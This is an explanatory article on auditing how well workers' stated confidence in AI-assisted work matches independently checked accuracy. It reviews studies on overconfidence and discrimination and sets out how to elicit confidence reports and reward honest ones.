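# Auditing AI-Assisted Work Against Workers' Stated Confidence

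## What the audit compares and the terms it uses

A confidence audit measures how well people know when their own work is right. A firm asks workers how sure they are of each piece of work they hand over, has somebody else check a sample, and compares the workers' confidence with the results of the check. The version described here covers work that people do with the help of an AI system.

Suppose an analyst uses AI to draft a two-page brief on a supplier. She reads the draft, fixes some wording, records that she is 95% sure it's correct, and sends it on. Three weeks later a colleague notices that the revenue figure on the first page comes from the wrong year. The analyst may have been overconfident, but one bad brief isn't enough to tell. Someone who is 95% sure expects to be wrong one time in twenty, and this may have been that time. To find out, the firm needs many briefs, each with a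 confidence figure that the worker wrote down beforehand and a verdict from someone who didn't write the brief.

The brief is an AI-assisted output, which is work that a person hands over after using an AI system to produce or check it. The 95% is the analyst's confidence report, her stated probability that the output is free of material error. A material error is a fault serious enough that the owner of the task would send the work back. In a brief about a supplier's finances, that includes revenue from the wrong year but not a stray comma.

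Workers state their confidence as a probability rather than a rating from 1 to 5 because an auditor can check a probability such as 0.7 by counting how often the worker is right when giving that number. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a review of ways to study people's knowledge of their own performance, point out that a rating of 4 means little outside the experiment that produced it.

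### The steps, and an invented firm

The audit runs in this order:

1. Workers report their confidence in each output when they hand it over, before anyone has checked it.
2. The firm draws a sample of outputs to check. It samples separately from each stratum, which here means a group of outputs with the same reported confidence.
3. An independent checker decides whether each sampled output contains a material error. This verdict is the reference judgment, and the firm scores the confidence report against it.
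4. The firm compares what workers said with what the checkers found.
5. The firm acts, or decides not to. It might train people, or it might require stricter review, which is a second person's check, or a more thorough one, before an output goes out. It might also plant seeded errors, known faults that someone puts into work on purpose to see whether anybody catches them.

No firm seems to have published results from running all five steps, so the support for the method comes from separate sources. A few professions routinely score stated probabilities against outcomes. Most of what researchers know about confidence in AI-assisted work comes from experiments, many of them on short tasks. Sample sizes and costs come from calculation.

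An invented firm makes the terms easier to follow. Its workers hand over 10,000 AI-assisted outputs a month and use only three confidence levels. Suppose, unrealistically, that checkers could go through every output and never made a mistake. They would find this:

| Reported confidence | Outputs | Accuracy | Outputs with a material error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,000 | 85% | 900 |
| 80% | 2,500 | 80% | 500 |
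| 60% | 1,500 | 60% | 600 |
| All (mean 86%) | 10,000 | 80% | 2,000 |

Accuracy is the share of outputs that independent checking finds free of material error. The confidence gap is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. For the whole firm, the gap is 6 percentage points. All of it comes from the top row, where workers' stated confidence was 95% and accuracy was 85%. A confident error is a material error in work given the top confidence level, and there were 900 of these.

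Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, used nearly the same measure in an experiment with 732 people, who judged from photographs whether strangers were over 21. Among people working without AI, confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 points. The researchers measured ability separately, as how often a person judged correctly. A mediocre judge of ages can therefore have no gap between the two, if their confidence is as low as their accuracy.

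### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy. For example, work that people report with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The invented firm's workers are well calibrated at 60% and 80% but badly calibrated at 95%.

This is a stricter condition than a gap of zero, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Something similar happened in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts. The average forecast probability was within one percentage point of the overall frequency of the events, but forecasts at the separate probability levels were typically off by about 13 points. The analysts' forecasts were too close to 50% at both ends of the scale, so the paper's correction moved forecasts of 75% up to 90% and forecasts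 of 25% down to 10%.

Discrimination, a different quality, is how well confidence reports separate right outputs from wrong ones, however high or low the reported confidence is on average. Psychologists also call it resolution or metacognitive sensitivity. People can have either quality without the other.

Ines marks every output as 80% likely to be right. Of her last hundred outputs, eighty were right, so her calibration is perfect. Suppose a reviewer has time to recheck twenty of them. Because Ines gave them all the same confidence, the reviewer can't tell which are more likely to be wrong and, picking at random, will find about four of the twenty errors.

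Karl's numbers come from an example that Fleming and Lau made up. He is right only 60% of the time, and he marks every right output 90% and every wrong one 80%. His average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points above his accuracy, so anybody who took his figures at face value would trust his work too much. But because he marks only wrong outputs 80%, a reviewer who rechecks twenty of those will find twenty errors.

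Karl's case is easier to fix. Once the firm knows his habits, it can treat his 80% as a warning. This wouldn't work for Ines, because her stated confidence never varies. But a firm that computes only the confidence gap would praise Ines and worry about Karl. Most real workers presumably fall between the two.

The two examples also explain why the audit needs a report on each output. A firm could ask people once a year what share of their work is right. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review of how people of different ages judge their own memory and thinking, treats *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*

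 broadly, and covers both ways of measuring calibration: a single overall estimate and a judgment on every item. The overall estimate is cheaper. But, as Fleming and Lau explain, a single rating cannot separate a general habit of sounding sure from an inability to tell good work from bad.

### Confidence in what?

A confidence report concerns the finished output. People easily mistake it for trust in the AI tool or for the confidence the AI displays.

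The analyst with the supplier brief might think the tool is very bad with figures, so she might check each one against the accounts and then sensibly mark the brief 95%. A colleague might think the tool is excellent and still mark a brief 60% because the source documents contradicted each other. Asking either of them "how much do you trust the AI?" would measure their opinion of the tool, not their confidence in the brief.

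Survey evidence supports keeping such attitudes separate. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. Higher confidence in the AI was associated with less critical thinking, and higher confidence in oneself with more. These are correlations based on self-reports, so they don't establish causation, but a firm that combined the two attitudes into one score would lose the contrast. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) explains that the survey had separate questions about workers' ability to do the task without AI, the AI's ability to do it, and workers' ability to evaluate the AI's output. All three concern abilities rather than the probability that a particular brief is sound.

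People also report different levels of confidence in themselves and in an AI when researchers ask about each separately. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants rated their confidence in themselves higher than in the language model in all four versions of the interface, and the size of the difference depended on how the interface displayed uncertainty.

The AI's own confidence is the percentage that some systems show beside an answer. It describes the model's answer before the worker corrects, adds to or cuts any of it. It can also have the same weakness as Ines's reports. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated on average while giving right and wrong answers the same confidence, and reports that this happened on some of its datasets.

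A displayed percentage can also influence the person reading it. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous. They all practised with the same classifier, which was 94% accurate, but some saw cautious probabilities, some saw probabilities that matched its high accuracy, and some saw only its verdicts. When the novices later worked alone, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated. Their discrimination did not clearly improve more than anyone else's. So a firm that changes what its AI tool displays may shift its workers' confidence reports without making the workers better at spotting errors. If workers copy the displayed percentage into their reports, the firm ends up auditing the software's confidence instead of theirs.

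Confidence in an output also differs from understanding it. Koch (2026) observes in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a synthesis of research on AI and self-assessment, that two people can produce identical outputs but understand them to very different degrees. The audit would give their work the same score. Confidence can also rise for reasons that have little to do with quality. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), AI explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

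### How this differs from ordinary quality control

An ordinary quality controller who samples 100 of the invented firm's outputs at random will find about twenty with material errors. The record will show a 20% error rate, perhaps broken down by type of fault, but not whether the workers expected the errors.

How errors are spread across confidence levels affects what the firm should do next. A second firm could have the same 20% error rate, and so the same quality control rating, but with nearly all its faulty outputs marked 60% by workers. Rechecking everything marked 60% would catch most of that firm's errors. In the first firm, it would catch at most 600 of the 2,000 errors and miss all 900 that workers had marked with the highest confidence available.

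Mandel and Barnes note that overconfidence is hard to detect by reviewing individual cases. In the supplier brief, for example, a single error at 95% confidence looks about equally consistent with a well-calibrated analyst and an overconfident one.

Some firms may already hold much of the raw material. Pullinger and Rowlands (2025), in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, set out rules that have bound members of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body, since March 2026. According to RICS's *Key elements of the professional standard*, surveyors must make a written decision about the reliability of any AI output that will have a material impact on their service, and high-volume outputs call for random "dip samples". If surveyors put their view as a probability, on the same outputs that the firm samples, the firm could compare the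 two. (The word "material" does a different job there. An AI summary that a surveyor relies on in a report has a material impact even if it is flawless.)

### Fields that already score stated probabilities

Weather forecasters do this routinely. At the US National Hurricane Center, forecasters use their judgment to assign each area of disturbed weather a probability, in steps of 10%, of becoming a tropical cyclone within 48 hours and within seven days. After the season, the center compares these probabilities with its record of what formed. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The 48-hour probabilities were generally well calibrated, though somewhat too low in the 70–90% range. The seven-day probabilities were too low in the 10–30% range. The audit aims for this kind of finding, which identifies the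 levels at which people's stated probabilities are too high or too low.

Intelligence analysis is a closer parallel to office work because its product is a written report. The Canadian forecasts came from 15 analysts over about six years, and 94% were on the right side of even odds. Their calibration error came mainly from underconfidence. However, Mandel and Irwin (2021) write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and so don't know how accurate they are.

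The largest body of data comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to estimate the probabilities of world events accurately. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. Overconfidence was only about 3%, and it was most evident in the most confident forecasts, which is also where the invented firm has problems. The paper contrasts this result with an earlier long-running study of political experts, who were persistently overconfident. Among other disadvantages, those experts lacked timely and unambiguous feedback.

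In all three fields, unlike in most office work, later events show whether a forecast was right. A cyclone, for example, either forms within 48 hours or doesn't. Scoring can still be messy. Mandel and Barnes had outside experts code what happened, and about 20% of the forecasts with numerical probabilities couldn't be clearly scored because the forecasts were too vague or the events too mixed.

A supplier brief never resolves in this way. A colleague happened to notice the wrong revenue figure; otherwise the brief would have stayed in a folder and been assumed correct. For office work, the firm has to pay someone to judge whether the work is correct, and that person can be wrong too.

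## What studies show about confidence when people work with AI

Most experiments avoid this difficulty by setting tasks whose answers the researchers know. The researchers can then compare confidence with accuracy directly. If they also give the task to people without AI, they can see how much difference the AI makes.

In most of these experiments, people who worked with AI were overconfident in their answers. It's less clear that the AI caused this, because people without AI are often just as overconfident. A more consistent finding, and a more worrying one for a firm, is that people's confidence tends to stay high when the AI is wrong.

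### Overconfidence with AI and without it

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had ChatGPT-4o open beside each problem and had to send it at least one message before answering. On average, they solved 12.98 problems but believed they had solved 16.50, a gap of nearly 18 percentage points. ChatGPT on its own averaged 13.65, so participants did slightly worse than if they had copied its answers. Based on participants' own descriptions, the researchers classed 59% as trusting the AI heavily, meaning they pasted in the questions and accepted what came back.

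This first experiment had no group without AI, so the researchers compared its ChatGPT users with 3,543 people who had tackled the same problems in an earlier study. The ChatGPT users looked about twice as biased. In a second experiment, 452 people worked either with or without ChatGPT and were promised a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores. The group with ChatGPT solved 13.31 problems on average and believed they had solved 17.13, while the group without it solved 9.71 and believed they had solved 13.62. ChatGPT therefore raised scores by 3.6 problems and estimates by 3.5, so the gap between them barely changed.

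People seem to overestimate their scores even without ChatGPT, though someone who saw only the first experiment would probably blame ChatGPT. In both experiments, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026) tested 780 employed adults in Türkiye on 24 written workplace decisions, each with a recommendation from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Average confidence was 61.5% and accuracy was 47.5%, a gap of 14 percentage points. But the study had no group that worked without AI advice, so the results don't show how much of the gap the advice caused.

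People who work with AI are sometimes underconfident. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose three written cases with or without ChatGPT-4o. Both groups could also use ordinary websites and books. The students with ChatGPT named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others, but were slightly underconfident.

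These three studies report confidence in a form that allows a comparison with accuracy:

| Study and group | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues, second experiment, without AI | 68% | 49% | +20 |
| Fernandes and colleagues, second experiment, with AI | 86% | 67% | +19 |
| Mizrak and colleagues, with AI | 62% | 48% | +14 |
| Roemer and colleagues, group without AI | 61% | 32% | +28 |
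| Roemer and colleagues, AI group before using it | 52% | 46% | +6 |
| Roemer and colleagues, AI group after using it | 70% | 78% | −7 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures. For the logic problems, "confidence" is the share of the 20 that people believed they had solved.)

In the last three rows, the students in the AI group first diagnosed the cases without ChatGPT, and their overconfidence was already only 6 points. The rows are therefore not proof that ChatGPT eliminated a 28-point gap. With 34 students in each group and three cases per student, the two groups may have differed by chance. The fairer comparison is within the AI group, where accuracy rose by about 31 points and confidence by 18. In the logic experiment, accuracy and confidence rose together. Whether AI widens the gap depends on how much it improves people's work compared with how much it raises their confidence.

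### When the advice is wrong

An average over many tasks doesn't show what happens on the tasks the AI gets wrong, so several research teams have controlled the AI's errors to find out.

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that tempt people towards a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which hidden instructions made right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 points higher than without AI when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Consulting the assistant raised people's confidence even when it led them to wrong answers. Wharton Executive Education's account of the research (2026) notes that confidence rose although the assistant was wrong about half the time. Shimabukuro (2026), in a secondary summary written with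 AI help, puts the rise at 11.7 percentage points. If right and wrong advice were equally common, average accuracy rose by only about 5 points, less than the reported rise in confidence.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used AI advice that was wrong nearly all the time. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. Participants could always reply "I don't know".

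In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI answered "I don't know" 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those with access to it. In another, with 812 people, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 among participants with no money at stake, while their share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. If the confidence scores are read as percentages, people without AI were about as confident as their accuracy warranted, whereas people with it were overconfident by more than 60 points. Even when the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

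The office equivalent would be an analyst who stops flagging the parts of a brief she isn't sure about. Auditors would then rarely see reports of low confidence, and the firm might take this as a sign that the work had improved.

Wrong suggestions can also make doctors less accurate without lowering their confidence, though the effect is less dramatic. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to diagnose 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants diagnosed the full set alone, then immediately repeated it with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system but were made up by one of the researchers. Of these suggestions, 18 were right and 3 were wrong. Overall, accuracy rose from 64% to 75% and confidence from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale. On the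 three photographs with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 41% to 25% and confidence stayed at 3.2.

Confidence was of some use here. It was about a point lower on those three photographs than on the others, presumably because those three were harder to begin with. But the wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by 16 points without lowering their confidence.

Among the employed adults in Türkiye, the gap was about 11 points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong but hesitant, and 22 points when it was wrong and sounded certain. That fits the pattern, but it's weak evidence. Each scenario came with one fixed kind of advice, so the scenarios with confidently wrong advice may just have been harder. Mizrak and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone made wrong advice more damaging to accuracy, but the result was not statistically significant.

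### Whether confidence still points to the errors

A firm can allow for overconfidence like Karl's as long as discrimination is good, but the evidence on discrimination is discouraging.

In the first logic experiment, participants also rated their confidence after each problem, on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". The average was 82.5 out of 100 for right answers and 77.0 for wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues score discrimination on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the average was 0.62. This means that if one right and one wrong answer by the same person are picked at random, the right one has the higher confidence roughly 62% of the time. For 36 of the 246 participants, the ratings did no better than chance. A reviewer who rechecked the least confident answers first would find errors only a little faster than by checking in random order.

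Like the gap, this weakness may have little to do with AI. In the second experiment, the scores were nearly the same with ChatGPT (0.62) as without it (0.61).

The results for the medical students were different. Before they used ChatGPT, their more confident diagnoses were more often correct, and the same was true of students who never used it. Afterwards, Roemer and colleagues found no link between confidence and correctness. These students looked fine by the usual measure of overconfidence, with a gap of only −7 points, but a reviewer could no longer use their confidence to locate errors, as with Ines. The estimate rests on 34 students and about a hundred diagnoses, so the link may have weakened rather than vanished.

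One of the three cases suggests how this can happen. A 20-year-old woman had rheumatoid arthritis, which 73.5% of the AI group diagnosed correctly on their own. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile arthritis instead, and after consulting it only 52.9% were right. Two students asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their original, correct diagnosis. The answer to that kind of question would give a person a good reason to raise or lower their confidence, but half of the group asked no follow-up questions.

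The main contrary result comes from writing rather than diagnosis. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat or a camping trip, a task closer to ordinary office work than a logic puzzle is. In the second of two experiments, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive an AI-written plan or no advice. An AI then scored each finished plan by how many steps it shared with a model answer. People who were more confident before they started wrote more complete plans, and this relationship was equally strong with and without advice. The researchers conclude that people were well calibrated overall and that the advice didn't change this.

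The result is only partly reassuring for an audit. Participants rated their confidence in planning the event from 1 to 7 rather than as a probability, so the finding is closer to discrimination than to calibration. It also concerns confidence before the task, whereas an audit collects confidence afterwards. Once the researchers took earlier confidence into account, participants' confidence after writing the plan had no clear relation to how complete it was. Participants therefore had some idea beforehand of how well they would do, but apparently learned little more about their performance from doing the task.

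In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice. Among those who asked for it, the more confident people wrote slightly less complete plans. This pattern didn't appear when the researchers assigned the advice at random, so it may reflect who chooses to ask for help.

Both experiments found that people had a blind spot for important steps the researchers had deleted from the AI's plans before participants saw them. In the second experiment, people who saw the AI's plan included 18% of the deleted steps, compared with 25% among people who saw no plan. The AI-assisted plans were still more complete overall, covering 55.5% of the model answer against 43.5%. A reader of such a plan would see more detail than usual and might not notice what was missing, and the same could easily be true of the person who submitted it.

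### What makes people surer

If confidence sometimes rises without accuracy, something other than better work must be raising it. A study of mammograms asked people for their reasons.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten doctors training in radiology grade images of 223 breasts on a standard five-step scale of suspicion for cancer. Four weeks later, the doctors reviewed the same images with their own earlier grades and the output of a commercial AI system. The share of readings with high confidence (4 or 5 out of 5) rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with a two-expert panel barely changed, from 46.6% to 47.6%.

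In 325 of the 2,230 readings, residents changed their confidence but not their grade. For 83% of these changes, the reason they chose was that they trusted the AI over their first judgment, and for fewer than 6% it was that the AI had pointed out something they'd missed. So most of the extra certainty came from the AI's opinion rather than from another look at the image.

With AI, residents' readings improved in the cases that matter most. Among breasts that the experts placed in the top two grades of suspicion, the share that residents also placed there rose from 72% to 82%. The study had no group of residents who read the images a second time without AI, so residents may have become surer just from seeing their earlier answers again.

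An AI that displays its own confidence can influence people more directly. In a randomised experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves drifted towards the confidence the AI displayed, and that the drift could persist after the AI was removed. The drift made most users' calibration worse. This seems to conflict slightly with the white blood cell experiment, in which practising with a cautious AI improved novices' calibration. Both results make sense if people adopt the AI's level of confidence whether or not it matches their ability, since a cautious AI would then improve an overconfident novice's calibration, while a very confident AI would worsen the calibration of someone who already judged their own limits well.

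The kind of help may matter too. In a short conference paper, *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) gave people diagnostic tasks with different kinds of AI support. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who worked alone. Those who handed over only the judgment became overconfident, while those who also handed over remembering the information became underconfident. Perhaps people who have done almost none of the work no longer feel able to vouch for it. If that's right, a firm shouldn't assume that heavier use of AI always raises confidence.

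### What good calibration is worth

The age-guessing experiment by Caplin and colleagues suggests that calibration affects how much AI improves people's work. Seeing an AI's estimate on half of the photographs raised the accuracy of 493 participants by an average of 6.9 points, from a base of about 65%. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more, a 20% larger benefit. People with low ability who knew their ability was low gained the most, nearly 10 points.

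Overconfident people lost out mainly by overruling the AI on photographs where it was right, and underconfident people by deferring to it where it was wrong. People who know roughly how good they are can better decide when to listen to the AI.

Caplin and colleagues measured calibration on photographs that people judged without help, so their measure describes how well people know their own unaided ability. An audit of AI-assisted outputs measures how well people know the quality of the finished work, and the 20% may not carry over to it. The researchers also observed that better-calibrated people gained more, but they didn't change anyone's calibration, so the study doesn't show whether improving it would have the same effect.

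### From experiments to professional work in late 2026

None of these studies recorded people's confidence in work they did for their own employer and then checked that work. The mammograms came from real patients, but the residents read them as an exercise, and the Turkish employees made decisions for imaginary organisations. The survey by Lee and colleagues collected real examples of AI use, but only through self-reports. A firm therefore can't use these studies to estimate the gap between confidence and accuracy in its own briefs and reports.

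Experiments with deliberately wrong advice show how people respond when an AI errs, but they don't measure how often it errs. Marcoccia and colleagues used Step 3.5 Flash because it failed on nearly all of their questions. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. With one of those models, many of the participants who trusted the AI would have been correct, and their confidence would have looked much more reasonable.

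Shaw and Nave's puzzle results allow a rough calculation of how an AI's reliability affects the gap between confidence and accuracy. Accuracy rose 25 points when the AI was right and fell 15 when it was wrong, while confidence rose 11.7 points in either case. At these rates, an AI that is right half the time raises confidence more than accuracy, so the gap widens. The two rise equally when the AI is right about two times in three, and the gap narrows if it's right more often than that. The calculation assumes that people would treat a reliable AI as they treated an unreliable one, which is doubtful, since they'd probably come to trust it more. It also assumes that people benefit from correct advice. In a study of 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading AI explanations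 lowered accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement.

Still, the general point seems right. The ChatGPT model in the logic experiments solved 68% of the problems on its own, and the best systems of late 2026 are far more accurate. The 18-point and 19-point gaps in those experiments are therefore a poor guide to what a firm would find now on tasks of similar difficulty. Workers might even be underconfident, as the medical students were. But people give better tools harder work, so the error rate in a firm's actual outputs may fall by less than the tool's progress suggests.

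There's less reason to expect better discrimination. Suppose the invented firm's tool improves until 98% of its 10,000 monthly outputs are right, and workers report 95% confidence in every one. The confidence gap is now −3 points, which looks like slight underconfidence. But 200 outputs still contain a material error, all 200 are confident errors, and the confidence reports don't help identify them. An AI that is nearly always right also gives people fewer chances to learn what its mistakes look like.

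It's also unclear how far results from students and online volunteers apply to professionals. An analyst with a supplier brief knows the subject, has hours instead of a minute or two, and can check a figure against the accounts. Participants in the logic experiments had nothing comparable to check their answers against. The analyst may also have more to lose from an error than a participant who risks a small bonus.

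In the one study here that compared people by years of practice, experience gave little protection against being misled. On the three eardrum photographs with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of clinical work and from 35% to 17% among medical students. Hedman and colleagues conclude that less experienced people were misled more often, but they use a different measure, which also counts the correct answers people reached after the wrong suggestion. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because there were only three such photographs and 34 doctors in the most experienced group. Those doctors remained the most accurate group throughout, but their confidence was 3.2 after the wrong advice, almost the same as the 3.3 they reported without it.

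## How to ask workers for their confidence

Experiments on logic problems and eardrum photographs can't tell a firm how large its own confidence gap is, so the firm has to ask its own workers. A form with two questions is enough for most work, and the analyst with the supplier brief could fill it in within a minute:

1. How likely is it that an independent checker would find no material error in this brief? (Give a percentage.)
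2. Is there anything in the brief that you could not verify? If so, what?

Experiments shed light on some parts of this design, mainly timing and incentives. The rest follows from what the firm will later compare.

### What the question should say

The percentage has to refer to the same event that the checker will judge. If the form asked "How confident are you in this brief?", one analyst might answer about the figures and another about whether the client will like it, and the firm could never show that either was wrong. The phrase "an independent checker would find no material error" describes something that either happens or doesn't. The form should also define "material error" and give one or two examples from that kind of work.

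This wording makes workers predict the checker's verdict as well as judge the brief. An analyst who is certain of her figures but thinks the checkers are erratic might sensibly answer 85%. Asking "Is the brief correct?" would avoid that, but her answer and the checker's verdict would then concern slightly different things. It seems better to keep the wording and show workers some past verdicts, so they know what the checkers object to.

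The question is whether this brief is right, rather than what share of the analyst's briefs are right. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a guide for economists who run experiments, Healy recommends asking for the probability of a single event because it's one number. A belief about a share is more complicated, since the analyst might think the share is probably 90% but could be 70%, and it isn't obvious which figure she should report.

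### Whole deliverables and separate claims

One percentage is enough for a two-page brief, but confidence in longer work is harder to state, especially when an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) has done most of it. Suppose an agent produces a 40-page market study containing 50 claims that matter. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, and errors occur independently, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. An analyst who feels 98% sure of each claim could easily write 98% for the whole study.

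Errors often aren't independent. If most of the claims come from the same spreadsheet, they may all be right or all be wrong, which makes the chance of a clean study higher than 36%. So the firm can't work out confidence in the whole study from confidence in each claim. It has to ask workers about the whole study, since that's what the owner accepts or sends back.

For long work, workers should also state their confidence in a few claims on which the conclusions depend, such as the size of the market and its growth rate. A reviewer can use these answers to decide where to look. Asking about every claim in a report that makes 50 would probably produce hasty answers, and it would still miss omissions, which don't belong to any claim. In the event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, people with an AI-written plan tended to overlook missing steps.

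### Percentages, fixed levels or words

Words such as "fairly sure" are easy to use, but an auditor can't check them, and the same is true of ratings from 1 to 5. A firm that prefers words should print a percentage beside each one.

A full percentage scale avoids this problem. In the age-guessing experiment, Caplin and colleagues used a slider from 0 to 100 with no starting position, because people tend to stay near whatever value they see first. For the same reason, a firm shouldn't use a form that already has 95% filled in.

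Fixed levels are quicker and give the firm enough outputs to sample at each level. But if the levels are too far apart, rounding can look like overconfidence. In the invented firm, a worker who believes a brief is 88% likely to be right will pick 95%, the nearest of the three levels. If such briefs are right 88% of the time, the worker is calibrated, but the audit will show a gap of 7 points. Rounding could explain part of the 10-point gap in the invented firm's top row.

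The example uses only three confidence levels to keep the arithmetic short. A real firm would do better to offer 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, plus a box for anything lower. Rounding to the nearest level then shifts a worker's belief by at most 5 points if it is above 50%, and by at most 2.5 points if it is above 90%, where most reports are likely to be.

### Before the AI's answer, after it, or after checking

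Researchers often ask for confidence before people see the AI's answer. In one experiment in *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), participants predicted people's incomes and stated their confidence, then saw an AI's recommendation and made a final judgment. This order is useful for studying when people defer to the AI, because it records how sure they were of their own answer. It's less useful for auditing finished work, because an analyst who hasn't yet seen a draft can say how well she knows the supplier but doesn't have a brief to rate.

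The audit needs the confidence a worker reports when she hands over her work, because that report describes what the firm is about to release. A report made just after she reads the AI's draft captures her first impression instead.

An earlier confidence rating can still help to locate a problem. The medical students studied by Roemer and colleagues gave more informative confidence ratings before they used ChatGPT than afterwards. From the later ratings alone, the researchers would have learned that confidence was a poor guide to errors, but not that it had been a better guide an hour earlier.

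For a small share of its outputs, a firm could ask workers to report their confidence both when they have a draft and when they hand over the work, and save the unedited drafts for the checkers. If confidence typically rises from 80% to 95% between the two reports while accuracy hardly changes, the workers' own checking is reassuring them without catching many errors.

### When workers can't verify something

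An analyst may report 60% confidence because she checked the revenue figure and found two sources that disagree, or because she had no way to check it. In the first case the brief may need a second opinion, and in the second someone needs access to the accounts to check the figure. The form's second question distinguishes these cases.

Workers will probably say "I could not verify this" less often than they should. In the film-detail experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, a small fine for wrong answers, with a reminder before every question, raised the use of "I don't know" only from 2% to 8% when participants could request AI advice. Asking the analyst to name the claim she couldn't verify may work better than giving her a box to tick, because she has to go back through the brief to answer.

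Her answer shouldn't replace the percentage. If it did, workers could keep their most doubtful work out of the audit, and the remaining reports would make them look better calibrated than they are.

### Whether asking changes the work

Asking an analyst to state her confidence as a percentage may prompt her to recheck a revenue figure, but it may also make her feel that she ought to sound sure. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for confidence encouraged guessing. Among people with no AI and no money at stake, "I don't know" made up 17% of answers in the experiment that asked for confidence and 32% in the next one, which didn't. But these were separate experiments, so something else may have caused the difference.

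A firm can test whether asking for confidence affects accuracy by asking on a random half of its outputs and checking a sample from each half. If the half with the question is more accurate, that's good news, but the firm's accuracy figures describe work done with the question in place.

### Rewarding honest reports

Many workers will answer honestly because somebody asked them to. A firm that wants to reward honesty as well can use the quadratic scoring rule. Count the outcome as 1 if the checker finds no material error and 0 otherwise. The worker's penalty is then

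(report − outcome)²

and a smaller penalty earns a larger bonus. (The average of this penalty over many reports is the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy.)

Suppose the analyst believes the brief has probability *p* of being right and reports *r*. With probability *p* her penalty will be (1 − *r*)², and with probability 1 − *p* it will be *r*². On average she expects

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

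The last term, *p*(1 − *p*), doesn't depend on what she reports. The term before it, (*r* − *p*)², is zero when she reports what she believes and positive otherwise, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting honestly. If she is 70% confident, she expects a penalty of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

The penalty has to be the squared distance between the reported confidence and the outcome. If the distance weren't squared, a worker who is 70% sure her work is right would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. This would push anyone who thinks their work is probably right to claim certainty.

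But squaring the error also means that a small lie adds very little to the expected penalty. Suppose the firm sends everything reported below 80% for extra review. The analyst who is 70% confident can avoid the review by reporting 80%, which raises her expected penalty only from 0.21 to 0.22.

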